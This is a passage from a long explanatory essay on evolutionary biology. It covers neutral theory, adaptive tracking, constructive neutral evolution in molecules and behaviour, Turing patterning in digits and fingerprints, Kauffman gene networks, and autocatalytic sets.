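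The two sides are partly talking about different theories, which de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues think has hampered the whole debate. If the neutral theory requires that selection never disturbs neutral variation, the chromosome data refute it. But Kern and Hahn acknowledge that the data don't show whether beneficial or harmful alleles cause most of the disturbance, and the theory has always allowed selection to remove harmful ones. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* adds that a mutation carried along by its neighbour is still nearly neutral itself. Frequent disturbance of this kind would also lower the effective population size and so strengthen drift.

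Selection on neighbouring genes does not change the neutral substitution rate either. A beneficial mutation is equally likely to arise beside any copy of a neutral gene, so a new neutral mutation still has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation. This fits Kern and Hahn's report that, in fruit flies, regions with little recombination vary less within the species but are no less different between species. The chromosome data are therefore strong evidence against the simple neutral account of variation within species, but much weaker evidence against the claim that most substitutions are neutral.

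### Benefits that do not last

Even a small proportion of beneficial mutations should produce far more substitutions than neutral mutations do. By the fixation formula given earlier, a beneficial mutation in a large population is about 4Nes times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one, or 40,000 times as likely with an effective population size of 10 million and an advantage of 0.001. If just 1 per cent of amino-acid mutations had this advantage, amino-acid substitutions would accumulate about 400 times as fast as synonymous ones, relative to the opportunities for each. But in comparisons between species, the ratio of these two rates is almost always below 1.

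*Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that beneficial mutations are about that common in laboratory yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. Song and colleagues used deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make many mutated versions of a gene, grow the cells that carry them together, and record which become more common. They calculate that with mutations like these, about 99 per cent of amino-acid substitutions should be beneficial, and these substitutions should accumulate more than 10,000 times as fast as synonymous ones.

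They argue that most of the benefits are temporary. A mutation that helps yeast on one food source often harms it on another, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. The mutation starts to spread, but conditions change and selection makes it rarer again before it can reach fixation. The change in conditions doesn't affect neutral mutations, so over long periods they make up most of the substitutions. In the team's simulations, the environment changed every 2 to 200 generations, and this process usually produced a pattern that looked neutral.

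The explanation depends on temporarily beneficial mutations being harmful on average. In the paper's supplementary discussion, Song and colleagues say that only a negative average, rather than one near zero or slightly positive, produces both the low substitution rates and the low values of α seen in nature.

They also tested the idea with yeast that evolved for 800 generations. They kept 12 populations in each of 10 changing environments, each made up of 10 growth media, and compared the results with yeast kept on a single medium. *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) had earlier found signs of antagonistic pleiotropy in one of two changing environments. The new experiment found them in at least nine of ten. Beneficial mutations also made up a smaller share of the changes when conditions varied.

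The ratio of amino-acid to synonymous change also fell, but not by much. One of the paper's referees put it at roughly 0.8 to 1.8 in changing environments, against 1.5 to 2 in constant ones. Most of the range for changing environments is above 1, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't reproduce the low ratios found between species.

The journal published the referees' reports with the paper, and several objections concern the figure of 1 per cent:

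- The main data set covers 21 genes that cells can live without. In essential genes more mutations would be lethal, so beneficial ones may be rarer. Song and colleagues reply that fewer than a fifth of the genes in yeast and *E. coli* are essential, so leaving them out changes the predicted rates very little.
- Many of the measured benefits are tiny, and a stricter statistical threshold might reclassify them as neutral. The team tried stricter thresholds, and also assumed that beneficial mutations were ten times rarer than measured. The predicted rates were still far too high.
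- Laboratory conditions are artificial. The paper discusses this at length, but only measurements in natural conditions could settle it. A mutation may help yeast in a flask and be of little use anywhere else.

In his signed report, the biologist Olivier Tenaillon questioned the timing. Beneficial mutations have time to reach fixation if conditions change slowly, and they hardly spread at all if conditions change very quickly. Song and colleagues answer that natural environments change on every time scale, and suggest that the process may matter even more in animals and plants than in microbes. Tenaillon thinks the opposite is just as possible, because a long-lived organism experiences many conditions in its lifetime and few mutations will be beneficial in all of them.

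Adaptive tracking departs less from Kimura than the paper's claim to have rejected the neutral theory suggests. In the model, most mutations that become fixed are neutral, as he said. If the model is right, he was wrong about the supply of beneficial mutations and about what happens within a species in the short term. The model also implies that slow amino-acid change is not evidence that a population has reached its best possible state, because the population may be constantly adapting to conditions that change before it can catch up.

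### Mutations that repair earlier damage

Some beneficial mutations only reverse slightly harmful ones that drift had fixed. They are beneficial even though the environment has stayed the same. In the protein encoded by *SELE*, for example, the amino acid serine changed to proline at one position in an early ancestor of monkeys and apes, then changed back to serine in the green monkey lineage.

Latrille, Joseph and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how common such repairs are in *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals*. They compared 14,509 genes across 87 mammals and estimated how well each amino acid works at each position, assuming that this had stayed the same throughout mammalian evolution. Broadly, an amino acid that keeps appearing at a position in different lineages probably works well there. They used the estimates to predict which mutations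 should be repairs, then looked for those mutations in 28 populations of horses, cattle, goats, sheep, green monkeys and humans. They had left these animals and their closest relatives out of the original comparison, so the predictions were independent of the test.

Only about 1 per cent of possible amino-acid mutations were predicted repairs, but they made up 10 to 13 per cent of the substitutions in the lineages leading to the six groups. These repairs reached fixation 1.17 to 1.75 times as often as synonymous mutations, which suggests a small benefit. Latrille and colleagues estimated that repairs made up 15 to 45 per cent of all beneficial mutations in 24 of the 28 populations, and 22 to 35 per cent in the five human populations.

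The exact share is uncertain. The average over all 28 populations was 30 per cent, but it fell to 14 per cent when the researchers excluded a class of mutations that occur unusually often, and rose to 43 per cent with a different statistical model. If several lineages adapted independently in the same way, the method could wrongly count their adaptations as repairs. But it also misses repairs in which a mutation at one position compensates for damage at another, so the true share could be higher.

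In a stable environment with a constant population size, repairs at some positions balance new damage at others, and the population gets no better adapted. The McDonald–Kreitman test can't distinguish repairs from new adaptations, so some of the substitutions it counts as adaptive may only have returned a protein to an earlier state.

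## How complexity can grow without being selected for

Cells normally copy a gene into RNA and use the copy as instructions for building a protein. In *Trypanosoma brucei*, the single-celled parasite that causes sleeping sickness, many of the RNA copies made in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, are useless until the cell corrects them. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, count more than 1,000 short "guide" RNAs and 70 proteins in the editing system, which inserts or deletes the RNA letter U at over 3,000 places. The finished proteins do the same work as those of related species without this system.

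In 1999 Arlin Stoltzfus argued that editing may bring no benefit, although biologists would usually look for one. He described a process he called constructive neutral evolution, in which a system comes to need more parts, or more interactions between its parts, without any of the steps making the organism fitter. Most neutral mutations leave a protein about as complicated as it was, but in this process they add up towards greater complexity.

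### From coincidence to dependence

The bread mould *Neurospora* provides a simpler case than the parasite. Some genes contain introns, stretches that the cell must cut out of the RNA copy before building the protein. In the mould's mitochondria, some introns fold and cut themselves out, as their ancestors did. Others need help from a protein called CYT-18, whose main function is to attach an amino acid to the small RNA that carries it.

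One possible history is that an intron lost the ability to cut itself out, and CYT-18 then evolved to help. But the broken intron would have harmed the mould, so selection would probably have removed it. Even if it had spread by chance, the population would have had to survive until the remedy arose. Stoltzfus proposed the opposite order:

1. CYT-18 happens to stick to the introns, perhaps because their folded shape resembles that of its usual RNA partner. The introns still cut themselves out, so this makes no difference.
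2. A mutation damages an intron so that it can't fold properly by itself. With CYT-18 already attached, the intron keeps its shape, and a mutation that would have been harmful is neutral.
3. The mutation reaches fixation by drift. The mould now needs CYT-18 to cut out that intron.
4. Mutations that stop CYT-18 from binding have become harmful, and purifying selection removes them.

There is some evidence for the first step. In some species, CYT-18 binds to introns but does not help cut them out, so the binding may well have evolved before splicing depended on it.

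### Why the process works as a ratchet

Purifying selection keeps CYT-18 attached, but the intron could still recover. A mutation that repaired the intron would be as neutral as the one that damaged it, and could also spread by drift. Recovery is unlikely because there are far more ways to damage an intron than to repair it. Suppose one mutation would undo the damage and 20 equally common ones would add to it, all of them neutral while CYT-18 is present. The next mutation to spread will then add damage 20 times out of 21. If it does, the intron will need two repairs before it can work alone. If other introns have also come to rely on CYT-18, all of them must recover before the mould can do without its help.

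Mutation therefore gives the process its direction, and drift carries the mutations to fixation. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues explain in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (2021) that purifying selection both prevents the loss of the new dependence and removes mutations that the helper cannot mask. "Neutral" here includes nearly neutral changes. For example, an extra copy of a gene may upset the amount of protein a cell makes but still spread in a small population.

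Drift alone can also make a system more complex, but it has no tendency to do so. *The generality of Constructive Neutral Evolution*, by Tyler Brunet and Ford Doolittle, treats the ratchet as the feature that distinguishes Stoltzfus's process from drift. The ratchet depends on the balance of mutations in each system, so it is not a general law of increasing complexity. Where simplifying changes are more common or easier to tolerate, complexity should fall for the same reason.

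Patrick Covello and Michael Gray had already explained RNA editing in this way in 1993. On their account, the parasite's ancestors had enzymes that did other jobs. When these enzymes became associated with the first guide RNAs, which pair with a gene's RNA copy and direct the changes to it, together they could correct many places in many copies. Genes could then lose letters without harm, as long as a guide RNA covered the gap. Small deletions were more common than small insertions, so gaps accumulated. The first gap to reach fixation made editing necessary, and every later one made it harder to lose. A trypanosome that lost its editing system today would need repairs in all the affected genes at once.

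Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that this account rests more on logic than on evidence. They consider the case stronger for the spliceosome, a large assembly of RNA and protein that removes introns from the RNA copies of genes in the cell nucleus. These introns descend from ones that cut themselves out, and some of the spliceosome's proteins now support RNA structures that have degenerated.

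### Rebuilding an ancient proton pump

To test such a history directly, biologists can reconstruct the older, simpler version and see whether it works. In 2012 Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, did this for a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells and so makes some compartments acidic. The pump contains a ring of proteins. In animals and most other organisms with a cell nucleus, the ring has two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi it has a third, Vma11, and the pump fails if any of the three is missing. (Sources give six, eight or ten proteins in the fungal ring, but agree that there are three kinds.)

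Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated at least about 800 million years ago. Finnigan and colleagues used 139 present-day sequences from this protein family to build an evolutionary tree and calculate the most probable sequence of each ancestor. They then made the ancestral genes and put them into baker's yeast that lacked its own versions. Yeast with a faulty pump cannot grow in a medium rich in calcium, so growth showed that an ancestral protein worked.

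| Protein added | Yeast without Vma3 | Yeast without Vma11 | Yeast without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor before the duplication | Grows | Grows | Grows partly |
| Early Vma3 | Grows | Does not grow | Not enough alone for full growth |
| Early Vma11 | Does not grow | Grows | Not enough alone for full growth |
| Early Vma3 and early Vma11 | – | – | Grows |

The single ancestor could do both jobs, and each of its descendants had lost one. Together with a reconstructed Vma16, the ancestor also restored growth in yeast that lacked all three ring proteins. Where the calculation left an amino acid uncertain, the team tested the plausible alternatives, and the ancestral proteins still worked.

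Each protein in the ring must fit the neighbours on both sides. The team fixed the positions of ancestral proteins by fusing them to one side or the other of Vma16. The ancestor worked on either side, but early Vma3 worked only on the clockwise side and early Vma11 only on the anticlockwise side. Each descendant had therefore lost a surface that fits one of the neighbours, so the ring now needed both.

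Very small changes were enough for most of this. A single historical amino acid change at position 15 stopped the ancestor from doing Vma3's job, and another at position 22 greatly reduced its ability to do Vma11's. Mutations that spoil a surface are much more common than mutations that create a new function. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication*, a later comparison of many genomes, found at least eight other duplications that appear to have divided the same two jobs, which suggests the change happens fairly easily.

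The experiments show that loss of function was enough to make the third protein necessary, but not that drift fixed the mutations. Finnigan and colleagues allow that specialisation may have raised fitness, and the change at position 15 made the ancestor better at Vma11's role. A benefit of one part in 100,000 would be too small to see on a growth plate, but by the fixation formula given earlier, it would make a mutation about 40 times as likely as a neutral one to spread through a population of a million.

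The same method doesn't always support a neutral history. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe a reconstruction of vertebrate haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Its ancestors first formed pairs, perhaps with no benefit. When the pairs joined into groups of four, they immediately gained useful properties, including cooperativity, meaning that binding one oxygen molecule makes it easier to bind the next.

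### Proteins that can no longer separate

In 2020 Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues described a version of the ratchet that could affect thousands of proteins. They studied steroid hormone receptors, some of which work in pairs. UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* reports that the team reconstructed the ancient receptors and found that they worked just as well singly as in pairs. Yet the paired form has persisted for 450 million years.

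Some amino acids are hydrophobic, meaning that they mix with oil but not with water. A protein normally folds with these on the inside. If a mutation puts one on the outer surface, the protein may fold badly, and selection tends to remove the mutation. Where two proteins press together, however, the touching surfaces are hidden from water, so hydrophobic amino acids can build up there without harm, and mutation produces them often enough that they do. Eventually neither protein can work alone any more, because separation would expose its hydrophobic surface to water.

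The team then compared hundreds of paired proteins with related single ones in a database of protein structures. The surfaces where the partners met had nearly always become too hydrophobic for the proteins to separate safely. This is good evidence that the ratchet is widespread, but it doesn't show how many pairs are useless because, as Hochberg points out, useful complexes become locked together in the same way. His view that cells contain many useless complexes is plausible, but establishing it would require functional tests like those his team carried out on the receptors.

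The receptors also show why biologists can't infer a trait's origin from the harm that losing it would cause. Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection in the origin and maintenance*, argue that a trait now maintained by purifying selection may never have been built by positive selection. They note that if a designer had created eyes, selection would still remove mutations that caused blindness. The same caution applies to the previous section's estimates of functional DNA, since conservation between species doesn't show that the DNA first spread because it was useful.

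### Objections and tests

The best-known critic of the theory is the biochemist Dave Speijer. In *Does constructive neutral evolution play an important role* (2011), he welcomes it as an explanation for isolated oddities in cells, and as a reaction against explaining everything by selection, but objects to treating it as a major cause of complexity in all organisms. He argues that it fails to explain the patterns seen in complex processes, and that its supporters dismiss selective alternatives too quickly. He warns that biologists might stop looking for better explanations if they accepted it too widely.

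Selection could also explain some of this complexity. Some biologists have suggested that RNA editing provides useful genetic variation. In ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, some genes lie in scrambled pieces that the cell must put in order, and at least one species can assemble the pieces in different ways to make different proteins. A suggestion by Thomas Cavalier-Smith answers the argument that a defect could not have come before its remedy. He proposed that mitochondrial mutations might have spread during a period of low oxygen, when they did little harm, and that selection favoured editing once the oxygen returned. This is possible, but it requires special circumstances that Stoltzfus's account does not.

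Defenders reply that both kinds of explanation can be true of the same system. Selection may build the helper that later masks defects. It may also improve a system that grew by drift, as it probably did with the editing machinery. This reply weakens the objection but makes the theory harder to refute, since evidence of selection at one stage does not rule out neutral evolution at another.

Speijer has also suggested that constructive neutral evolution merely restates the familiar fact that neutral mutations can spread. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit reply that it is what mutation, drift and selection produce under particular conditions, not a new force, and that it predicts a steady increase in complexity that drift alone does not. The reply is fair, but the prediction has little content until someone measures how strongly mutation favours complexity in a given system. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues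 admit that the theory is still largely verbal. Nobody has settled how much spare capacity reduces an organism's fitness, or how many defects that capacity can mask.

Biologists can test particular cases in several ways. The easiest is to compare a complex system with its simpler relatives and check whether it does anything more. For example, mitochondria have their own ribosomes, the assemblies that build proteins. The yeast version has 73 protein subunits and the trypanosome version has 126, yet both make only a small set of proteins for the same energy-supplying machinery. This comparison can miss a function that nobody has thought to look for. Ancestral reconstruction is a better test, though it is difficult to apply to ancient systems because selection has had so long to modify them. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit also cite a 2024 study of duplicated genes by Philippe Després and colleagues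 as an experimental demonstration of the process.

### Could behaviour grow complex in this way?

Almost all the proposed cases concern molecules and cells. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit argue that the same process could affect the behaviour of whole animals. Their main example is the egg-laying ritual of stingless bees. In one species, workers bow to the queen and tremble while she taps them with her antennae and forelegs. The workers dash in and out of the cell as they fill it with food, and one of them lays an egg for the queen to eat before she lays her own. Related species push, grasp or dart at each other instead, or freeze as if hypnotised.

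They suggest that the ritual began with a simple signal. A worker tapped the queen with her antennae when a cell was ready, and the tap made the queen strongly inclined to lay. Later a mutation made workers dart at the queen after tapping. Darting is usually aggressive and might have started a fight, but a queen already intent on laying would ignore it. The mutation would then be neutral and could spread by drift. The tap would now also prevent fights, so other odd movements could accumulate without provoking them.

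This is a hypothesis about how the ritual could have evolved, and nobody has observed the steps. But biologists have observed that the rituals vary greatly between species, and that queens placed in another species' colony often still manage to lay. These facts suggest that many of the movements are unnecessary. They don't show that the movements spread by drift, because selection can also produce varied rituals, for example when workers and queens evolve in response to each other.

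The evidence is better for burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcasses of small animals and feed them predigested meat. In some species most larvae survive without care after hatching, but those of *Nicrophorus orbicollis* usually die without fluid from their parents' mouths, even if researchers give them liquefied meat. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit propose that adults guarding their brood originally left digestive fluid on the carcass by accident. Mutations that weakened the larvae's jaws or digestion would then have done no harm, and would have spread until the larvae could not live without the fluid.

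In experiments with burying beetles, populations that received parental care had more genetic variation than populations deprived of it, which quickly lost much of theirs. Changes in population size did not explain the loss. Parental care therefore seems to shield mutations that would otherwise be harmful, which is one step in the proposed process. The experiments did not show such mutations reaching fixation by drift, or parental care becoming more elaborate as a result.

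Terry Ord and Joan Garcia-Porta made a wider comparison of animal signals such as frog calls, birdsong and lizard displays. They tested whether ecological or social conditions predicted differences between species better than a neutral model based only on the species' family tree. The neutral model ranked first in seven of 13 comparisons, second in four and third in two, which is respectable against three to six alternatives. But a good fit to the family tree doesn't establish that drift caused the differences, and it is even weaker evidence that a ratchet made the signals more complex.

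Catherall-Ostler and Dixit predict that differences in complexity should follow the strength of drift. However, complexity should grow faster in small populations only if the added steps are slightly harmful, because the rate of neutral substitution does not depend on population size.

They also consider why the process might be rarer in behaviour than in molecules. A protein that sticks to the wrong partner does almost no harm, whereas a dance takes time and energy, so fewer changes in behaviour may be neutral. But behaviour depends on many genes and on interactions between individuals, so one animal has many chances to mask another's defects. They conclude that the evidence is limited so far, and that the best test would be to watch the process happen. Removing a behaviour and measuring the harm would not be enough. An *N. orbicollis* larva now needs its parents' fluid to survive, but that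 would be true whether the feeding spread because it helped larvae or the larvae lost an ability they once had.

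## Self-organisation in chemistry, gene networks and embryos

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that two chemicals can turn a uniform tissue into regular spots or stripes just by reacting with each other and diffusing. This was surprising because diffusion normally evens out concentrations, as when ink spreads through water. Biologists have since found good evidence that some embryos use Turing's mechanism, and it is now the best-tested case of self-organisation in living things.

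### How two chemicals make a pattern

In the textbook version, one chemical, the activator, promotes its own production and that of another, the inhibitor, which suppresses the activator and diffuses faster. A place that happens to have slightly more activator than the rest makes more of both chemicals, but much of the inhibitor spreads into the surrounding tissue. Too little inhibitor remains to stop the activator from building up there, while the inhibitor that spreads reduces the activator in the surroundings. The next peak can form only where the inhibitor runs out. *Self-organized BMP signaling dynamics underlie the development and evolution of digit segmentation* explains that the inhibitor's range therefore sets the spacing of the pattern.

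A small calculation shows when this works. Let a and h be the amounts by which the activator and the inhibitor exceed their normal levels at some point x in the tissue, and suppose that they change as follows:

∂a/∂t = a − 2h + ∂²a/∂x²

∂h/∂t = 2a − 3h + d ∂²h/∂x²

By itself, an excess of activator grows at rate 1 and an excess of inhibitor decays at rate 3. Each chemical affects the other with strength 2. The last terms describe diffusion, which is d times as fast for the inhibitor as for the activator. If both chemicals are evenly spread, any excess dies away, because the loop through the inhibitor (2 × 2 = 4) is stronger than the activator's growth multiplied by the inhibitor's decay (1 × 3 = 3).

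Now take an excess that rises and falls along the tissue in waves of length L. Diffusion flattens the waves, which lowers the activator's growth rate to 1 − q and raises the inhibitor's decay rate to 3 + dq, where q = (2π/L)². The waves grow if

(1 − q)(3 + dq) > 4

If both chemicals diffuse at the same speed (d = 1), the left side never exceeds 3 and the tissue stays uniform. At d = 9, the left side just reaches 4, when q = 1/3. So in this example, a pattern forms only if the inhibitor diffuses more than nine times as fast as the activator.

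At that threshold the wavelength is 2π√3 × √(D/r), or about 11√(D/r), where D is the activator's diffusion rate and r is its growth rate. Making every reaction four times as fast would halve the distance between stripes, while making both chemicals diffuse four times as fast would double it. The spacing does not depend on the size of the tissue, so a wider tissue gets more stripes.

Chemists took almost four decades to make such a pattern. According to *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, a commentary on Turing's paper, a group in Bordeaux reported the first in 1990, a band of stationary spots in a strip of gel. A year later, researchers switched a similar system between spots and stripes by changing the concentrations. According to the commentary, the mechanism probably doesn't explain much of an embryo's overall body plan, because in many species proteins from the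 mother already make one side of the egg different from the other. Other mechanisms can also produce regular patterns. Fruit-fly embryos, for example, have evenly spaced stripes of gene activity that look like a Turing pattern, but separate stretches of DNA control individual stripes.

### Fingers and fingerprints

To show that an embryo uses the mechanism, biologists have to identify the chemicals and change them. In 2014 Jelena Raspopovic and colleagues proposed that the digits of a mouse's paw begin as a Turing pattern. The protein Sox9, which starts cartilage formation, appears in stripes where the digits will be. Sox9 stays inside cells, but the signalling proteins Bmp2 and Wnt diffuse between them. Bmp2 raises the level of Sox9 and Wnt lowers it.

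*The evolutionary origin of digit patterning* describes this network as a substrate-depletion process, which differs from the textbook version. In this process, a growing peak uses up a substance it needs. More of the substance diffuses in from the sides, leaving the neighbouring tissue short of it, which again prevents a second peak from forming close by.

Raspopovic and colleagues' model reproduced the five stripes, and *LimbNET*, which describes a platform for simulating limb development, reports the same result from a rerun of the model. The rerun also matched experiments on cultured limb cells. A bead soaked in BMP raised Sox9 nearby, while a bead soaked in Wnt lowered it nearby and raised it further away. The rise further away is hard to explain if each cell simply responds to the amount of Wnt it receives.

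As *A “Numerical Evo-Devo” Synthesis for the Identification of Pattern-Forming Factors* points out, the model produces five digits only because it also includes gradients of Hox and Fgf, which start at the far end of the limb and control the stripes' spacing. This lets the stripes fan out as the paw widens instead of splitting into more digits. Biologists are still working out the network's other components. In simulations, *WNT signaling coordinately controls mouse limb bud outgrowth* added several components that affect Wnt, and the larger network could still form a pattern. The same three core proteins help to pattern the cartilage in catshark fins, but so far the evidence comes from very few species.

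Glover, Sudderick and colleagues (2023), in *The developmental basis of fingerprint pattern formation and variation*, tested the mechanism more directly. Fingerprint ridges begin to form around the 13th week of pregnancy. Two signalling pathways, WNT and EDAR, promote ridge formation, and BMP proteins inhibit it. In cultured fetal skin, extra WNT increased the activity of a gene for one of the BMPs. This fits the mechanism, in which the activator must produce its own inhibitor.

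The experiments on pattern used mice, which have simple ridges across their toes:

- Blocking WNT stopped the ridges from forming.
- Removing EDAR signalling produced spots instead of stripes.
- Increasing EDAR signalling made the ridges thicker and further apart.
- Blocking BMP made the ridges broader.

When the team changed the corresponding parts of a simulated Turing system, it gave the same results. The team also checked whether the ridges form because overcrowded skin buckles or because they copy a pattern in the tissue below, and found no sign of either. They could not rule out that other inhibitors work alongside the BMPs.

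On a human fingertip, ridges start in up to three places: on the raised pad in the middle, near the nail, and beside the crease of the last joint. The ridges spread from each place in a wave, and form a Y-shaped junction where three waves meet. Glover and colleagues simulated arches, loops and whorls, the main types of fingerprint, by changing the timing, position and angle of the starting points. Ridges improve grip and help us to feel textures, so selection may well preserve them, but it need not have favoured one person's whorl over another's loop.

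Other tissues combine diffusion with different processes. The review *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development* reports that cells in developing feathers also move towards a chemical signal and press on the skin. It concludes that no single mechanism is likely to explain the pattern.

### Networks of genes as switches

Liver cells and nerve cells have the same genes but use different ones. In 1969 Stuart Kauffman asked how much order of this kind would arise in a network that nobody had designed. In his model, each of N genes is either on or off and takes inputs from K genes chosen at random. Each gene has a randomly chosen rule that determines whether each combination of inputs turns it on or off, and all the genes update at once.

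Here is a network of three genes, each with two inputs. A turns on if B and C are both on, B turns on if A or C is on, and C turns on if A or B is on. We write 1 for on and 0 for off, in the order A, B, C.

| Now | Next | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | All off |
| 001 | 010 | Alternates between 001 and 010 |
| 010 | 001 | Alternates between 001 and 010 |
| 011 | 111 | All on |
| 100 | 011 | All on |
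| 101 | 011 | All on |
| 110 | 011 | All on |
| 111 | 111 | All on |

There are only eight states and each has a single successor, so the network must eventually repeat itself. The state or cycle it settles into is called an attractor, and this network has three. Kauffman interpreted attractors as cell types. The "all on" attractor has the stability a cell type should have, because the network returns to it if we switch off any one gene. But switching on a single gene in the "all off" state moves the network permanently to another attractor.

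Larger networks are orderly or chaotic depending on K. Flipping one gene affects K others on average, and under random rules each of those has an even chance of changing its response. One change therefore causes about K/2 changes at the next step. With K = 1 the disturbance dies out, and most genes settle into a fixed state. With K = 3 it spreads, and the network can run through an enormous number of states before repeating itself. K = 2 is the borderline, or critical, case, and Kauffman suggested that living cells are close to it.

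Kauffman at first underestimated how fast the number of attractors in critical networks grows with N. From computer samples, he concluded that it grew roughly as the square root of N, which was appealing because an animal also has far fewer cell types than genes. Random sampling had missed attractors that very few starting states lead to. *Insights from number theory into the critical Kauffman model with connectivity one* (2023) recounts that Kauffman and Joshua Socolar later revised the estimate to growth faster than N. Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein then proved, in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, that the average number grows faster than any power of N.

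The number of attractors can even grow exponentially with the number of genes, N. *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* (2023) proves this for a simpler kind of critical network in which each gene has one input. In these networks, the number of attractors grows as (2/√e)^N, or about 1.21^N, so adding 100 genes multiplies it by more than 200 million.

Many of these attractors may have no biological meaning. In the three-gene example, the alternation between 001 and 010 exists only because all the genes update at the same time. If they update one at a time, the network soon leaves the cycle and ends up all on or all off. The proofs refute Kauffman's explanation for the number of cell types, but not his more basic point that a network can have several stable patterns of activity without selection having built each one.

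### Molecules that help to make one another

Kauffman also applied random networks to the origin of life. Selection needs something that reproduces, so it can't explain the first thing that did. He suggested that life began with a group of molecules that collectively made more of themselves, although none could copy itself alone.

Gabora and Steel (2021), in *An evolutionary process without variation and selection*, give the modern definition of such an autocatalytic set. It is a set of reactions that starts from a "foodset" of molecules already present in the environment. Each reaction must have a catalyst that is either in the foodset or made by the set, and the reactions must be able to build all their ingredients from the foodset.

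Suppose the foodset contains two building blocks, X and Y, which can join as XY or as YX. If XY catalyses the formation of YX, and YX catalyses the formation of XY, the two reactions form an autocatalytic set. Neither would form one alone. (The first XY has to arise by a slow reaction without a catalyst.)

Kauffman argued that such sets become likely once there are enough kinds of molecule, because the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of kinds. With two building blocks and chains of up to five units, there are 62 kinds of chain and 196 ways of making one by joining two others. With chains of up to ten units, there are 2,046 kinds and 16,388 ways, so the number of reactions per kind of molecule rises from about three to about eight. If each molecule has some small chance of catalysing each reaction, then a set that includes most of the molecules should appear quite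 suddenly once the maximum chain length passes a certain point.

Gabora and Steel mention laboratory systems of RNA molecules that replicate together and fit the definition. But the definition doesn't include reaction speed, so a set may satisfy it and still fail in practice because its molecules break down or drift apart faster than the reactions replace them.

### Raw material, limits and adaptation

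Biologists and philosophers have used examples like these to support three claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that self-organisation supplies variation on which selection can act. A Turing network can turn a small genetic change into an orderly new pattern, such as the spots that replaced ridges in mice without EDAR signalling. If the new pattern helps its bearers to reproduce, selection can spread it. Glover and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that such variation exists, and few biologists would object to the claim.

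A stronger claim is that self-organisation limits which forms selection can produce. If a network can make only stripes or spots, selection for any other pattern will fail until mutation changes the network. This is plausible but harder to test, since a form may be missing from nature either because development can't produce it or because selection removed it. Some forms may also be common mainly because many genotypes produce them, as discussed in the next section.

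The most radical claim is that self-organisation can produce adaptation without any selection. For this to happen, something in the process has to make useful changes more likely than harmful ones. Convection cells and fingerprints don't support the claim, since a regular pattern need not be useful to anything.

### A group that shares its inventions

Gabora and Steel claim to have proved mathematically that this is possible. They imagine a group of identical autocatalytic networks, which could be early cells or, with ideas in place of molecules, human minds. One network responds to a new stimulus by making a product that benefits it. The product spreads to the others, and one of them turns it into a better product, which also spreads. No network is born or dies, and when products spread quickly the networks remain identical, so there is no variation for selection to act on.

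They model this with an urn that starts with one white ball. At each step they draw a ball at random. If it is white, they return it and add a ball of a new colour, which stands for a new product. If it is coloured, they replace it with a darker ball of the same colour, which stands for an improved version. New colours appear less often as the urn fills, so after 10,000 steps there are about 140 products, with about 70 versions each. If 10,000 members worked separately for the same time, they would take one step each on average, and the busiest would take about seven. Products therefore go through many more versions when members share them.

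But the mathematics does not show that the changes are improvements. *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, a 2024 paper by Zachar, Máté and Számadó, objects that Gabora and Steel simply assume this. It calls their model a triple lottery because the group must start with a network that can keep adapting, then meet only helpful stimuli and make only helpful products. Without these assumptions, the model resembles a standard model of how infections spread. When Zachar and colleagues added decay and imperfect copying to a simulation, the group no longer accumulated adaptations.

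In *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization*, Gabora and Steel (2024) reply that their theory does allow harmful changes, and that the critics' simulation contains no autocatalytic networks. They argue that harmful elements are less likely to become part of a stable network. Their example is a therapist whose encouragement gradually weakens a client's belief that he is stupid.

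The therapist, however, uses her knowledge to choose remarks likely to help, so the example doesn't explain where that knowledge came from. Zachar and colleagues are right about the 2021 model, in which the benefits are an assumption. The reply offers a possible reason why useful changes might last longer than harmful ones, but it doesn't show that useful changes outnumber harmful ones in any realistic chemistry.

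If networks do keep useful parts and lose harmful ones, one could also call that a kind of selection. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that reproduction in a population is just one way cumulative selection can happen, and that long-lived clonal organisms and whole branches of the evolutionary tree can adapt without it. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, present a computer model intended as a proof of concept. On this broader definition, Gabora and Steel's networks might adapt without reproducing, but they would still need selection to do so.

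### Springs that learn

"Natural induction" is a better candidate. In *Natural Induction*, Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) simulated a network of weights joined by springs. The weights pull on one another until they come to rest, usually with some springs still stretched or squashed, because no arrangement relaxes every spring. These springs store energy, and the problem is to find an arrangement that stores as little as possible. An ordinary network stops at the first arrangement it reaches where any small movement would increase the stored energy.

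Buckley and colleagues added two realistic features. Springs under strain slowly change their natural length, as real ones do, and occasional shocks scatter the weights to random positions. Each time the weights settle, the springs adjust slightly to that arrangement, which makes the network more likely to return to it. In a test with 15 weights, after the springs had adjusted to one arbitrary arrangement, over 98 per cent of random starting positions led back to it.

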